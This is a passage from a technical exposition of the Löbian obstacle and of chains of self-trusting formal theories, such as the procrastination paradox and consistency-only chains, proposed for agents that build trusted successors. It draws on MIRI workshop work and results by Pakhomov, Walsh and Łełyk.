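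2. In En, the axiom Con(ZF) implies ψ(n) immediately, and it contradicts the conclusion. So En proves that D(n+1) does not prove ZF inconsistent.
3. If D(n+1) does not prove ZF inconsistent, adding Con(ZF) to it produces no contradiction. So En proves that E(n+1) is consistent.
4. This proof is the same for every n, because it needs no calculation about n. PA can therefore prove "for every n, En proves that E(n+1) is consistent".
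5. The shifting argument now applies to E0, E1, E2 and so on, exactly as it did to the plain reversal. Every En is inconsistent.
6. Dn becomes inconsistent when we add Con(ZF), so Dn proves that ZF is inconsistent.

Every theory in the chain proves this sentence, which is false if ZF is consistent. If ZF were inconsistent, the sentence would be true, but D0 would be one of the theories PA+n, all of which are sound, and the line of successors would be finite. So the line can be endless only if every agent in it uses a theory that proves a falsehood.

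D0 proves that some number codes a ZF-proof of a contradiction. It therefore proves that there is a least such number n, that Dn has only the theorems of PA and licenses no successor, and so that the line of successors ends. But for each particular number k, D0 also proves by calculation that the guard holds at k, and so that the line continues past Dk. These theorems do not contradict one another, because a proof is finite and can use only finitely many of the calculations.

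Nonstandard models show how all these theorems can hold together. In any model of D0, the first number that codes a ZF-proof of a contradiction is a nonstandard number N. Within the model, the chain runs from PA+N through PA+(N−1) down to PA. The theories D0, D1, D2 and so on are at the top of this chain, and after any ordinary number of steps the line of successors is still infinitely far from PA. An agent at T+ω had to choose an ordinary number n for its successor, which fixed the length of its line. An agent at D0 makes no such choice, because its theory postulates a length larger than every ordinary number.

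A different guard would not help, because every endless chain of full trust over PA has only nonstandard models. *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports this theorem.

How much the falsehood matters depends on the goal. It is a Σ1 sentence, and the theories prove it, so they are not 1-consistent. Łełyk and Walsh observe the same of Visser's theories. The falsehood does not affect goals of Π1 form, because D0 is consistent and can refute any false Π1 sentence by calculation, so it proves none of them. An agent at D0 that proves the reservoir will never overflow is therefore right.

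The problem arises with goals that require something to happen. Suppose one of the reservoir's outlets opens only if a program finds a contradiction in ZF. D0 proves that this outlet will open, so an agent whose goal is for the reservoir to drain whenever it fills could license an act that seals every other outlet. If ZF is consistent, the reservoir will then never drain. The agent's successors cannot correct the mistake by reasoning from their axioms, because all of their theories also prove that the outlet will open.

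### Using D0 for everything

MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013), which announced the workshop's results, referred readers to a forum post by Fallenstein. One reader objected there that a computable sequence of computable theories always collapses into a single computable theory, so such a sequence could never be useful. D0 proves everything that the later theories prove, so on this view one might as well use D0 throughout.

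Fallenstein agreed that D0 is the union of all the theories in the chain, which follows from the containment lemma, but rejected the conclusion. If the existence of a stronger theory were a reason not to use D1, it would also be a reason not to use D0, because adding the axiom Con(D0) to D0 gives a stronger theory. The same reasoning would rule out PA and every other sound theory.

Fallenstein also pointed out that an agent at D0 can construct an agent that uses D1 but not one that uses D0. This is a good answer to the objection as the reader put it, because the reader compared the theories by what they prove, while the chain exists to make licensing possible. Löb's theorem prevents D0 from licensing a successor at D0. The designers could still exempt successors at D0 from needing a license, but the exemption would have the same limits as it did for an agent that climbs by a rule.

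In the same reply, Fallenstein denied wanting to use an unsound theory literally, and said that the defence applied equally to a chain of sound theories, each of which proves only that the next is consistent.

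## Why every chain of full trust asserts something false

No choice of guard could have made D0 sound. If a program can list an endless chain of theories in which each proves the full soundness schema for the next, then every theory in the chain proves something false. A story about a button shows why.

### The button that nobody presses

Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent with one goal, that somebody press a certain button. It does not matter when. At each step the agent can press the button, or it can do nothing and face the same choice at the next step with its code unchanged. Doing nothing needs a proof too, like any other choice of successor. If the agent trusts its successor, it can find one:

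1. Suppose the agent leaves the button alone now. At the next step its successor will either press the button or leave it alone too.
2. If the successor presses it, the goal is met.
3. If the successor leaves it alone, the successor has proved that somebody will press it later anyway. Whatever the successor proves is true, so somebody will.
4. Either way somebody presses the button, so leaving it alone now is acceptable.

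The successor and every agent after it are in the same position and reason in the same way, so none of them ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

Only the third step uses trust. The same reasoning is harmless in a line that descends from PA+7. The agent at PA+7 may leave the button to the agent at PA+6, and so on, but the agent at PA has no successor it can trust and must press the button itself, so the earlier agents were right that somebody would. In an endless line, each agent's proof relies on the next agent's proof, and none relies on an actual press.

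In Fallenstein and Soares's formal version, the gap is a value that the definition doesn't determine. Pressing the button is worth 1, and leaving it unpressed is worth whatever the successor's choice is worth. If the successor also leaves it unpressed, the definition only sets the value of leaving it equal to itself. Both 1 and the correct value, 0, satisfy that equation.

In that version the agent and its successor use one theory that contains its own soundness schema. Such a theory is inconsistent, so it proves everything, including that somebody will press the button. The guarded chain D0, D1, D2 and so on leads to the same outcome, even though all its theories are consistent if ZF is. Suppose the nth agent uses Dn and has enough time to check the guard at n. It then has the soundness schema for D(n+1) and finds the four-step proof, so it leaves the button alone. D0 proves that some agent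 presses the button, although none does. In the nonstandard models of D0 an agent does press it, but only after a number of steps larger than any ordinary number.

An agent that uses plain ZFC and whose successor uses the same theory cannot complete the third step, because ZFC does not prove its own soundness schema. The agent cannot justify waiting, so it presses the button at once. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way the procrastination paradox is solved in ZFC. They warn that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

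### From the button to a theorem

Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong proved the general result, which Yudkowsky calls the Procrastination Theorem. Suppose a program can list a sequence of theories T0, T1, T2, ..., each containing PA, and each Tn proves the soundness schema for T(n+1). Then none of the theories is sound.

The button yields a short proof. We can replace the agents with a formula P(n), read as "agent n presses the button". The diagonal lemma supplies a formula for which PA proves, for every n,

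P(n) ↔ Tn does not prove "P(k) for some k > n".

So an agent presses exactly when its theory does not prove that a later agent will. The first three steps of the proof take place inside Tn.

1. If P(n+1) holds, then P(k) holds for some k > n.
2. If P(n+1) fails, then T(n+1) proves "P(k) for some k > n+1", by the definition of P.
3. The soundness schema for T(n+1) then implies that P(k) holds for some k > n+1, and so for some k > n.
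4. So Tn proves "P(k) for some k > n". This is true for every n.
5. By the definition of P, P(n) is therefore false for every n, and so is the sentence that Tn proves.

It follows that every Tn has only nonstandard models, which is how Yudkowsky states the theorem.

The proof does not depend on how the theories come to trust one another, so it covers every possible guard. It also assumes less than the argument that made the plain reversal collapse, which needed a single proof in PA that every theory trusts the next. Here each theory only has to trust the next in fact, perhaps by a different calculation each time. The conclusion is also weaker, since it shows that the theories are unsound but not that they are inconsistent.

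The proof does not need full trust either. P(k) denies that any number codes a certain proof, so it is a Π1 sentence. "P(k) for some k > n" is therefore a Σ2 sentence, "there is a k such that for all p …". Each theory has to trust the next about only one sentence of this form.

### How much trust is too much

Logicians found the exact limit independently of the work on agents, while trying to explain why the theories mathematicians actually use always seem to be well-ordered by strength, when artificial ones need not be. In *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, Pakhomov and Walsh (2018) asked which kinds of trust allow an endless chain. They proved that if a program can list an infinite sequence of theories, and each theory proves the next one 2-consistent, then the first is not 2-consistent. The theories need to contain only elementary arithmetic, which is much weaker than PA. It includes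 exponentiation but allows induction only for formulas whose quantifiers have numerical bounds.

A theory is 2-consistent exactly when it proves no false Σ2 sentence, because the negation of a false Σ2 sentence is a true Π2 sentence. This is also equivalent to proving no false Π3 sentence. If a theory proves a false sentence "for all x, φ(x)", where φ(x) is Σ2, then φ(n) is false for some number n, and the theory also proves φ(n).

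The unsoundness theorem follows. A sound theory is 2-consistent, and the soundness schema for T(n+1) implies that T(n+1) is 2-consistent. If T0 were sound, an endless chain of full trust starting at T0 would be a sequence of the kind that Pakhomov and Walsh rule out. The same argument applies to the chain starting at any later Tn, so none of the theories is sound.

Their proof drops the first theory from the sequence. It works in elementary arithmetic with an extra axiom DS, the sentence "some program lists a sequence of theories containing elementary arithmetic, in which the first theory is 2-consistent and each theory proves that the next is 2-consistent".

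1. Take a sequence T0, T1, T2, … of the kind DS describes, and drop T0. A program can also list the remaining sequence T1, T2, T3, ….
2. Let F be the sentence "in the remaining sequence, each theory proves the next 2-consistent". F is true. It is a Π2 sentence, because it claims that for every position in the sequence there is a proof.
3. T0 is 2-consistent, so T0 with F as an extra axiom is consistent.
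4. T0 proves that T1 is 2-consistent. Together with F, this means that the remaining sequence is also of the kind DS describes. So T0 with F proves DS.
5. T0 contains elementary arithmetic, so elementary arithmetic with DS is consistent.

Elementary arithmetic with DS therefore proves its own consistency, which makes it inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem. So elementary arithmetic refutes DS, and no such sequence exists.

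The third step requires only that T0 be compatible with the fact that the later theories vouch for one another, not that T0 prove it. Because this fact is a true Π2 sentence, 2-consistency guarantees the compatibility. The step would fail if T0 were only 1-consistent, since 1-consistency guarantees compatibility only with true Π1 sentences.

Pakhomov and Walsh show that the difference is real by constructing a computable sequence of 1-consistent theories, each of which proves the next 1-consistent. They use IΣ2, the part of PA that allows induction only for Σ2 formulas. The nth theory is elementary arithmetic with an axiom that makes two claims about some number p:

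- p codes a proof in IΣ2 of a false Σ1 sentence.
- Starting from elementary arithmetic, one can add statements of 1-consistency for p − n rounds, and the result is still 1-consistent.

IΣ2 is sound, so there is no such p. But for any particular n, elementary arithmetic can check that every Σ1 sentence with an IΣ2 proof encoded by a number up to n is true. The nth theory therefore proves that p is larger than n, so at least one round remains and the theory can justify trust in the next one, which has one round fewer. As in the guarded chain, the theories assume a length larger than every ordinary number.

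These theories are unsound too, but unlike D0, they prove no false Σ1 sentence, because the false axioms in the sequence of Pakhomov and Walsh are compatible with every true Π1 sentence. "Some agent presses the button" is a Σ1 sentence if each agent is a program that eventually decides what to do. So if an agent in this chain leaves the button alone because it has proved that a later agent will press it, it is right. The procrastination proof therefore cannot succeed for every agent, and some agent will run out of time to search for a proof and will press the button.

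### Chains that no program can list

Antonio Montalbán and Volodymyr Shavrukov independently asked whether the theorem could fail for a slightly less accessible sequence, one where a program guesses the nth theory and may revise its guess finitely many times without ever announcing that the guess is final. Walsh still listed the question as open in 2021. Łełyk and Walsh found that the answer depends on how a formula describes the sequence.

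A formula can either name, for each n, a program that lists the axioms of the nth theory, or pick out those axioms directly, as the formula A(n, x) did for the chains that begin with R0 and D0. If a program can list the sequence, the choice makes no difference, because each theory can calculate the next one. Otherwise a theory may be unable to tell which theory comes next, and it is then unclear what trusting the next theory means. The nth theory might prove the 2-consistency of the particular program that in fact comes next, or it might prove only the general statement "whichever program comes next, its theory is 2-consistent".

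Łełyk and Walsh obtained these results for endless sequences of 2-consistent theories that each trust the next to be 2-consistent:

| What the formula describes | Such a sequence exists with | No such sequence exists with |
|---|---|---|
| The axioms directly | a Π1 formula | a Σ1 formula |
| A program, where each theory trusts whichever program comes next | a Π2 formula | a Σ2 formula |
| A program, where each theory trusts that particular program | no example given | a Σ2 formula, if each theory proves that there is a next one |

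A Σ2 formula can define the programs if and only if a program that revises its guesses can find them. The answer is therefore no for a sequence of programs, subject to the proviso in the last row, and yes for a sequence of axioms.

The sequence in the first row uses a stronger version of Visser's guard. Let U be IΣ2 plus the axiom that one can add statements of 2-consistency to PA for any finite number of rounds. If every Σ2 sentence with a U-proof coded by a number up to n is true, the nth theory is PA plus the axiom "the next theory is 2-consistent". Otherwise, it is just PA. The condition always holds because U is 2-consistent, but no program can check it in general, since that would require deciding which Σ2 sentences are true. This definition gives a Σ2 formula. Łełyk and Walsh then replace the axiom with long repetitions of itself, whose length encodes the numbers needed to check the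 condition, which reduces the formula to Π1.

An agent could not use this sequence to license successors. Since the condition always holds, the designers could print the axioms of every theory in the Σ2 version, each of which is PA plus one sentence. The nth theory proves the 2-consistency of whatever theory the formula assigns to n+1. To license a successor that uses the printed axioms, an agent using the nth theory would also have to prove that the formula assigns those axioms to n+1, which requires proving that the condition holds at n+1. If every theory could prove this, the printed list would be a chain of the kind that Pakhomov and Walsh rule out. So at least one agent in the line cannot prove that its successor's printed axioms are those of the theory it trusts.

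This limit applies to any line of agents that are programs, provided their surroundings are also computable. A program can then simulate the first agent until it builds a successor, read off the successor's theory, simulate that successor, and so on. This lists the theories used in the line, so the theorem of Pakhomov and Walsh applies however the agents choose their successors. The theorem could fail to apply only if the choice of theories depended on something that no program can simulate.

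Łełyk and Walsh prove their negative results for m-consistency for every m ≥ 2, and the formulas they exclude become more complex as m rises. A chain of sound theories with full trust would meet the requirements for every m at once. So if each theory trusted whatever the formula assigned to the next place, no formula of arithmetic, however complex, could describe the chain.

Such chains do exist if we don't require them to be definable. Some computable orderings contain endless descents, but no formula of arithmetic defines any of them, even with a predicate for arithmetical truth. Suppose we repeat the soundness schema along such an ordering, starting from PA. If some of the resulting theories were unsound, there would be a first unsound one, because otherwise we could define an endless descent among them. The argument that Turing's progressions are sound at genuine notations rules out a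 first unsound theory here too. All the theories are therefore sound, and any endless descent gives a chain in which each theory proves the soundness schema for the next. An agent could not follow such a chain, because it could not compute which theory comes next.

### How much the false belief matters

Arguably, designers need not worry much about an agent that uses D0. Its false theorems about the button are all claims that somebody will eventually press it, without specifying when. D0 can calculate what the agents do up to any particular step, and because it is consistent, it proves nothing that contradicts the calculation. So a deadline removes the paradox. If the goal is that somebody press the button before step 1,000, the agent at step 999 cannot prove that waiting is acceptable, so it presses.

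Discounting also prevents endless waiting. Suppose a press after k steps is worth 0.9^k. Waiting is worth at most 0.9 and pressing now is worth 1, so the first agent presses. Fallenstein and Soares use discounted goals in one of their partial solutions. Also, no real line of agents will be endless, and a reasoner's mistakes about infinite situations may never matter in practice.

The last point is the weakest, because a finite line of agents fails too. The first agent does not press the button at step 0, and if the line stops after a million steps, nobody will have pressed it. The agents would behave differently only if they knew when the line would end and their goal took this into account. Many ordinary goals, such as draining the reservoir whenever it fills, have no natural deadline.

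Designers who replaced proofs with another method would still have to check for the paradox, because the informal reasoning about the button requires only enough trust in a successor's reasoning. Fallenstein and Soares note that the probabilistic system of Christiano and colleagues is vulnerable to almost the same paradox.

The argument for not worrying is sound for goals with deadlines or discounts, but the designers must supply these. An agent at D0 will not add a deadline on its own, because it can prove that somebody will press the button even without one.

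## A chain that vouches only for consistency

An agent whose only goal is that the reservoir never overflows does not need to trust its successor about buttons. It only needs the successor to be right about Π1 sentences, and a theory gets those right if it is consistent. At the MIRI workshop of December 2013, Paul Christiano and Benja Fallenstein used this fact to build a chain in which each theory asserts only that the next is consistent:

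C(n) is PA plus the single axiom "if ψ(n), then C(n+1) is consistent".

The guard ψ(n) is the same as in the chain D0, D1, D2, ..., except that it concerns ZFC instead of ZF. After checking ψ(n), Cn proves that C(n+1) is consistent.

### Why every theory in the chain is sound

Fallenstein's consistency proof follows the one for D0. If some number n were the first to code a contradiction in ZFC, Cn would have the same theorems as PA, C(n−1) the same as PA + Con(PA), C(n−2) the same as PA + Con(PA + Con(PA)), and so on to C0. ZFC proves that all these theories are consistent, and the rest of the proof shows, as before, that C0 is consistent if ZFC is.

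The consistency of each later theory follows from that of the one before it. If C(n+1) were inconsistent, Cn could prove this by calculation. But Cn also proves that C(n+1) is consistent, so Cn would be inconsistent too.

Since C(n+1) is consistent, the only axiom Cn adds to PA is true, so Cn is sound. The same argument does not work for the D chain, because the axioms of Dn are true only if D(n+1) is sound, which depends on D(n+2) being sound, and so on without end.

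The argument that D0 proves ZF inconsistent also fails for this chain. It relied on Dn proving that if D(n+1) proves the Σ1 sentence "ZF is inconsistent", then that sentence is true. Cn cannot make the same inference about C(n+1), because it asserts only that C(n+1) is consistent, and a consistent theory may prove a false Σ1 sentence.

Fallenstein adds that the guard can be "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in C0", which does not mention set theory. The diagonal lemma allows this self-reference. If C0 were inconsistent, it would have the same theorems as PA with n rounds of consistency statements, where n is the least code of a proof of a contradiction in C0. PA proves this implication, so anyone who believes that PA with any finite number of such rounds is consistent should believe that C0 is too.

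This guard gives the designers a reason to accept C0 before they build anything, which they lacked for D0. PA+1 proves that PA is 1-consistent, and so that PA stays consistent when any true Π1 sentence is added. By induction on the number of rounds, PA+1 proves that every finite round of consistency statements is consistent. It therefore proves that C0 is consistent, which implies C0's extra axiom. Since PA+1 also proves the soundness schema for PA, it proves the full soundness schema for C0, just as a parent can trust PA with Goodstein's theorem added once it has proved that theorem. An agent at PA+1 can therefore license a successor at C0 for any goal. If the goal is a Π1 sentence, the line of successors can then continue indefinitely.

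### Strength along the chain

Cn proves every theorem of C(n+1), because C(n+1) adds only one Π1 sentence to PA. As in the D chain, the proof-theoretic ordinal can therefore fall only finitely many times before it becomes constant.

Fallenstein conjectured that this holds from the start, with every Cn having PA's ordinal, ε0, but had not had time to check. The conjecture is correct if the ordinal measures the induction that a theory can prove, because Cn is PA plus one true Π1 sentence, and adding such a sentence does not change that ordinal.

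The finer measure, which counts rounds of consistency statements, gives every Cn a higher value than PA. Every Cn contains PA with any finite number of these rounds, just as every theory in the D chain contains PA+k for every k. Fallenstein's argument also applies to this measure, so the ordinals stop falling at some point, although each theory still proves the next consistent.

The theories in the chain cannot prove results like Goodstein's theorem, which stays unprovable when one adds true Π1 sentences to PA. Designers who need that theorem can build the chain on a stronger sound theory, such as PA+1, with a matching guard.

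### Goals that a finite calculation could refute

To license a successor, the parent needs one theorem that covers every act: "for every b, if C(n+1) proves Safe(b), then Safe(b)". Fallenstein's example of a suitable goal is "do not destroy the world", read as "for every t, the world is not destroyed before time t". He assumes the world is computable, so a bounded calculation can determine what happens before any given time. The argument in Cn then goes as follows.

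1. The successor performs b only if C(n+1) proves "for every t, if the successor performs b, the world is not destroyed before time t".
2. Suppose this sentence is false. Then the successor performs b, and there is a particular time by which the world has been destroyed.
3. Simulating the world up to that time confirms both facts. C(n+1) contains PA, so it can turn the simulation into a proof.
4. C(n+1) then proves both the sentence and its negation, so it is inconsistent.
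5. But C(n+1) is consistent, so the sentence is true.

The proof treats b as a variable, so it covers acts that the parent has never considered.

A calculation must also be able to confirm whether the successor performs b. A finite simulation can confirm that the successor starts a certain program at noon, but not that it keeps the gate shut forever. A false claim that begins "if the gate stays shut forever" might therefore never produce a contradiction in C(n+1). Designers can avoid this problem by describing acts as finite steps.

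Many goals that require something to happen become Π1 once they have a time limit. "Whenever the reservoir fills, it drains within two days" is a Π1 sentence, because a single case of slower draining refutes it.

### Discounted utility

A goal such as "never overflow" may be easy to meet by doing nothing, and designers usually want an agent that compares benefits. Fallenstein and Soares show that the chain can handle this if the agent discounts the future. Let u(a, t) be the expected utility at step t if the agent now takes act a, a number between 0 and 1. Let γ(t) be the weight of step t, with all the weights adding up to a finite total c. Before the agent departs from its fallback act f, it must have a proof that

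Σ γ(t)·u(a, t) ≥ Σ γ(t)·u(f, t), with both sums over all t.

Since both sums are infinite, this is not yet a statement that a computer can check case by case. Fallenstein and Soares replace it with an equivalent one:

for all T and T′, Σ(t≤T) γ(t)·u(a, t) + Σ(t>T) γ(t) ≥ Σ(t≤T′) γ(t)·u(f, t).

The left side is what a earns up to step T, plus the most it could earn afterwards. The right side is what f earns up to step T′. The first inequality implies the second because the left side is at least the full value of a and the right side is at most the full value of f. Conversely, the second implies the first because, as T and T′ grow, the left side falls towards the value of a and the right side rises towards the value of f.

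The infinite sum of the weights after T equals c minus the sum of the weights up to T. If the utilities, the weights and c are all rational and computable, a computer can check the inequality for each pair T and T′, so the whole statement is a Π1 sentence.

For example, take the button with γ(t) = 1/2^t, starting from t = 0, and let a press be worth 1 at the step when it happens and nothing at other steps. The fallback is to press at step 3, which is worth 1/8. Suppose a successor claims that never pressing is at least as good. Through step 4, the agent that never presses has earned nothing, and all later steps together weigh only 1/16, which is less than the 1/8 the fallback has already earned. The inequality therefore fails with T = 4 and T′ = 3, so any theory containing PA refutes the claim, and no consistent theory containing PA can prove it.

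A parent at Cn can prove that its successor will never do worse than the fallback. But if the successor claims to have found a strictly better act, the parent cannot conclude that it has. "Act a is strictly better than the fallback" is a Σ1 sentence, because if it is true, some finite T and T′ are enough to verify it. A consistent theory can prove a false Σ1 sentence.

### Goals that need more trust

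Without a time limit or a discount, the chain often fails to license anything. Suppose the goal is that the reservoir drains whenever it fills, however long that takes. To license a successor by the general argument, Cn would have to prove that every Π2 theorem of C(n+1) is true, which is equivalent to proving that C(n+1) is 1-consistent. Pakhomov and Walsh point out that, by a version of Gödel's second theorem, a 1-consistent theory cannot prove itself 1-consistent, even with the help of any true Π1 sentence. Since Cn is PA plus one such sentence, it cannot prove that even PA is 1-consistent.

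Other goals are further out of reach. "From some day on, the reservoir never leaks again" is a Σ2 sentence. A goal about a long-run average, such as keeping the reservoir dry on at least 90 per cent of days, is a Π3 sentence: for every margin, there is a day after which the proportion of dry days so far never falls more than that margin below 90 per cent.

### The theorem of Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay

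Logicians had found such chains long before 2013. Gaifman had asked whether a program can list an endless sequence of consistent theories, all containing PA, each proving the next consistent. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay independently proved that one can. As Łełyk and Walsh state the result, the theories can even be sound. The second half of the theorem, which ruled out the plain reversal, is that PA never proves, as a single statement, that every theory in such a sequence proves the next one consistent.

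Pakhomov and Walsh prove the second half by dropping the first theory, as they do for 2-consistent chains. Let DS′ be the sentence "some program lists a sequence of theories containing elementary arithmetic, in which the first is consistent, each proves the next consistent, and elementary arithmetic proves that they all do". They work in elementary arithmetic with DS′ as an extra axiom and take such a sequence T0, T1, T2, ….

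1. Elementary arithmetic proves that each theory from T1 onwards proves the next consistent. It can also verify that it proves this. T0 contains elementary arithmetic, so T0 proves both facts.
2. T0 proves that T1 is consistent. So T0 proves that the sequence starting at T1 is of the kind DS′ describes, and hence proves DS′.
3. T0 is consistent, so elementary arithmetic with DS′ is consistent.

Elementary arithmetic with DS′ proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent, and DS′ is false. In the version for 2-consistent chains, T0 only had to be compatible with the fact that the later theories vouch for one another. Here T0 proves that fact, so plain consistency is enough.

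For the chain C0, C1, C2 and so on, as for the D chain, PA proves the general statement only under the condition ψ(n).

An agent at Cn has to prove only that C(n+1) is consistent, not the general statement, and for this it checks the guard at a single number. The check is quick because its running time depends on how many digits n has. The agent in generation 10^100 checks a number of 101 digits. For any particular k, an agent can also prove that the next k generations will pass their checks.

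The general statement would be needed only to prove that the line never stalls, and the line's safety does not depend on that proof. The goal covers all future times, so the parent's proof that the successor's acts are safe also covers building a further successor. If the guard did fail at some n, the agent there would have only the theorems of PA and could not license a successor by this method. The acts it had already taken would still be safe.

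A small change to the guard also lets an agent build a successor without fixing its place in the chain. Suppose that ψ(n) fails as soon as any number up to n codes a contradiction, as in Łełyk and Walsh's version of Visser's chain. Then C0 proves the single statement that every later theory is consistent. The proof supposes that Ck is inconsistent for some k above 1. If the guard holds at k−1, then C(k−1) proves that Ck is consistent but can also verify that it is inconsistent, so C(k−1) is inconsistent. If the guard has failed by k−1, both theories have the theorems of PA, so C(k−1) is inconsistent too. Repeating this step shows that C1 is inconsistent, but C0 proves that C1 is consistent. An agent at C0 can therefore build a machine that reads k from a sensor and then uses Ck, but an agent at T+ω could not let a sensor set the level.

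### One step further, to 1-consistency

The 1-consistent theories that Pakhomov and Walsh constructed are unsound, because each asserts that IΣ2 proves a false Σ1 sentence. A construction by Łełyk and Walsh avoids this. Let V be IΣ1, the part of PA that allows induction only for Σ1 formulas, plus the axiom that one can add statements of 1-consistency to PA for any finite number of rounds and the result is still 1-consistent. The new chain B0, B1, B2 and so on has this definition:

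If every Σ1 sentence with a V-proof coded by a number up to n is true, then B(n) is PA plus the axiom "B(n+1) is 1-consistent". Otherwise, B(n) is PA.

V is sound, so the condition always holds. A program can list the axioms of Bn by listing those of PA while it searches for numbers that make the Σ1 sentences true. Once it has found them all, it adds the extra axiom.

The proof that B0 is 1-consistent adapts the familiar one. V proves that if V is not 1-consistent, then B0 is PA with finitely many rounds of 1-consistency, which is 1-consistent. So V together with the Σ2 sentence "B0 is not 1-consistent" proves that V is 1-consistent. If that sentence were true, this would contradict the version of Gödel's second theorem for 1-consistency, which also applies when a true Σ2 sentence is added to V.

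A 1-consistent theory proves only true Π2 sentences. B0 proves the Π2 sentence "B1 is 1-consistent", so that sentence is true, and the same argument applies to B2 and every later theory. Each Bn is therefore PA plus one true axiom, so it is sound. Every Bn also proves Goodstein's theorem, which follows from the 1-consistency of PA.

| Each theory proves that the next is | Goals this licenses | Can a program list a chain of sound theories like this? |
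|---|---|---|
| consistent | Π1 | yes |
| 1-consistent | Π2 | yes |
| 2-consistent | Π3 | no |

An agent at Bn can license a successor whose goal is that the reservoir drains whenever it fills, with no time limit. This is the same kind of goal that caused trouble with the button.

### The button on a 1-consistent chain

The published papers do not cover the button argument for a sound chain of this kind, so the following account is an inference from their theorems. Suppose agent n uses Bn and has a time limit that depends on n. It presses the button unless, within that limit, it finds a proof in Bn that some later agent will press. Because each agent decides within its limit, "some later agent presses" is a Σ1 sentence.

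Every Bn contains the procrastination proof that some agent after n presses. Either agent n+1 presses, or it has found a proof in B(n+1) that a later agent will, and Bn trusts B(n+1) about such sentences. Since every Bn is 1-consistent, these conclusions are all true. So infinitely many agents press, which means they failed to find, within their time limits, a proof that exists.

Checking the condition at n takes so long because agent n has to verify every Σ1 sentence with a V-proof coded by a number up to n. Some of these sentences state that a program halts on a given input, and the direct way to confirm them is to run the program. As n grows, they cover longer and longer runs of every program that V proves always halts, so the calculation eventually exceeds any time limit that such a program could compute.

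If PA could prove in one statement that every theory in the chain proves the next one consistent, agent n would not need this calculation. It could substitute n into the general proof, which would add little to the proof's length. Every agent with a reasonable time limit would then find the procrastination proof, no agent would press, and all the theories would prove a false Σ1 sentence. The theorem of Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay rules out such a general proof for any chain of consistent theories.

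A guard that is quick to check causes the same failure. Suppose the nth theory were PA plus "if ψ(n), then the next theory is 1-consistent", where ψ(n) is the original guard about ZFC. Each agent could check ψ(n) almost at once and find the procrastination proof, so nobody would press the button, and the theories would not be 1-consistent. This agrees with the proof that D0 asserts the inconsistency of ZF, a proof that uses trust in only one Σ1 sentence.

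The sound chain therefore escapes the paradox only in theory. Numbers that code actual proofs are enormous, so the condition at n is trivial to check for all the early agents. Given time to find a short proof that somebody will press the button, they all leave it alone. They are right that somebody will, but only after more generations than any real line could have. An agent at C0 does not trust C1 about Σ1 sentences, so it cannot use the procrastination proof. It presses the button immediately unless it can predict in some other way that a particular later agent will press it.

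## Trusting itself or an exact copy

By the containment lemma, an agent at D5 trusts D6 and every theory after it. It does not trust D5, by Löb's theorem, or D4, which contains D5 and proves it consistent. The agent can therefore trust the successors it builds, because it chooses their theories, but it cannot trust itself and may not be able to trust reasoners whose theories somebody else chose.

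Suppose the agent reads its own source code and finds that the program will act, at the next step, on any proof of safety in D5. To approve this program, the agent would have to trust D5, so it must first change the 5 in its code to a 6. An agent in the chain can run forever, but only by rewriting itself at every step.

Suppose an exact copy of the agent runs a second reservoir further down the valley. Like two agents at T+7, neither can prove that whatever the other does will be safe. Giving one of them a later index would allow trust in only one direction.

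The same difficulty arises when the agent finds a machine in its surroundings that searches for proofs in D5 and prints the theorems without their proofs. The agent could trust the output of a machine that used D6, although D6 is the weaker theory.

Two agents that use D5 can avoid part of the problem by agreeing to report only what they have proved in D6, so that each can believe the other's reports. They still cannot approve each other's actions, because both act on proofs in D5. The chain C0, C1, C2, ..., whose members assert only consistency, has the same limits, since Cn proves the consistency only of later theories.

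### Two aims the chain does not meet

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff distinguish two kinds of trust that a satisfactory agent should have. Reflective trust is trust in reasoning that the agent recognises as its own, and it would let the agent approve its own unchanged code or an exact copy. Naturalistic trust is trust in a reasoner that the agent encounters as part of the world, whether or not anyone built that reasoner to fit the agent's needs. They consider neither achieved. The chain lets an agent approve a successor only by assigning it a later index, which has nothing to do with how reliable the successor's reasoning is.

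One reply is that the agent already has this trust. *Escaping the Loebian Obstacle* argues that an agent that reasons in a logic L must believe, outside L, that L is sound, since otherwise it could not act on its own conclusions. That belief covers any proof in L, whoever found it, so the obstacle disappears.

This works for a machine that uses only L, as PA+1 works for a successor that uses PA. But an exact copy also holds the belief about L and acts on it, so to approve the copy, the agent needs to trust L and the belief together. If a program can apply the belief as a rule, Löb's theorem prevents that trust, as it did for the agent that moved up the progression by a rule.

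### A single theory with an unspecified number

Fallenstein found a way for parent and successor to use exactly the same axioms. Call the theory K. Its language is that of PA with one more symbol, κ, which stands for some natural number that the axioms leave unspecified. K consists of PA, with induction also for formulas that mention κ, and the following axiom for every formula φ(x, κ):

if κ > 0, then for every x, if K proves φ(x, κ), then φ(x, κ−1) holds.

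The diagonal lemma allows the axiom to mention K. What K asserts is a shifted form of its own soundness schema, in which each use of trust lowers κ by one. K is sound whichever ordinary number κ stands for, by an induction that starts from 0:

1. If κ is 0, the condition κ > 0 fails and the extra axioms are true. So every theorem of K is true when κ is 0.
2. If κ is 1, the extra axioms claim that whatever K proves is true when κ is 0. Step 1 established exactly this, so every theorem of K is also true when κ is 1.
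3. The same argument leads from each number to the next.

The theorem that every chain of full trust is unsound does not apply, because K does not prove its full soundness schema. K proves the schema only on the condition that κ > 0, and it cannot prove that condition, since κ > 0 is false when κ is 0.

In exchange, the designers have to restate the goal. Instead of requiring a proof that the reservoir never overflows, they let the agent act at step t once K proves that the act leads to no overflow before step t+κ. The agent can then license a successor that takes over at step t+1 with the same theory and the same rule:

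1. If κ is 0, the claim concerns only steps before t, when the agent knows that nothing overflowed.
2. If κ is above 0, the successor acts only if K proves that there will be no overflow before step t+1+κ.
3. The axiom replaces κ with κ−1, so there will be no overflow before step t+κ. This is what the parent had to prove.

The parent must also check that nothing overflows at step t while it builds the successor. In its own reasoning, each agent in the line looks only κ steps ahead. The designers know that each theorem of K is true for every value of κ. So if K proves that an act causes no overflow before step t+κ, they can conclude that it never causes one, although K cannot draw this conclusion itself.

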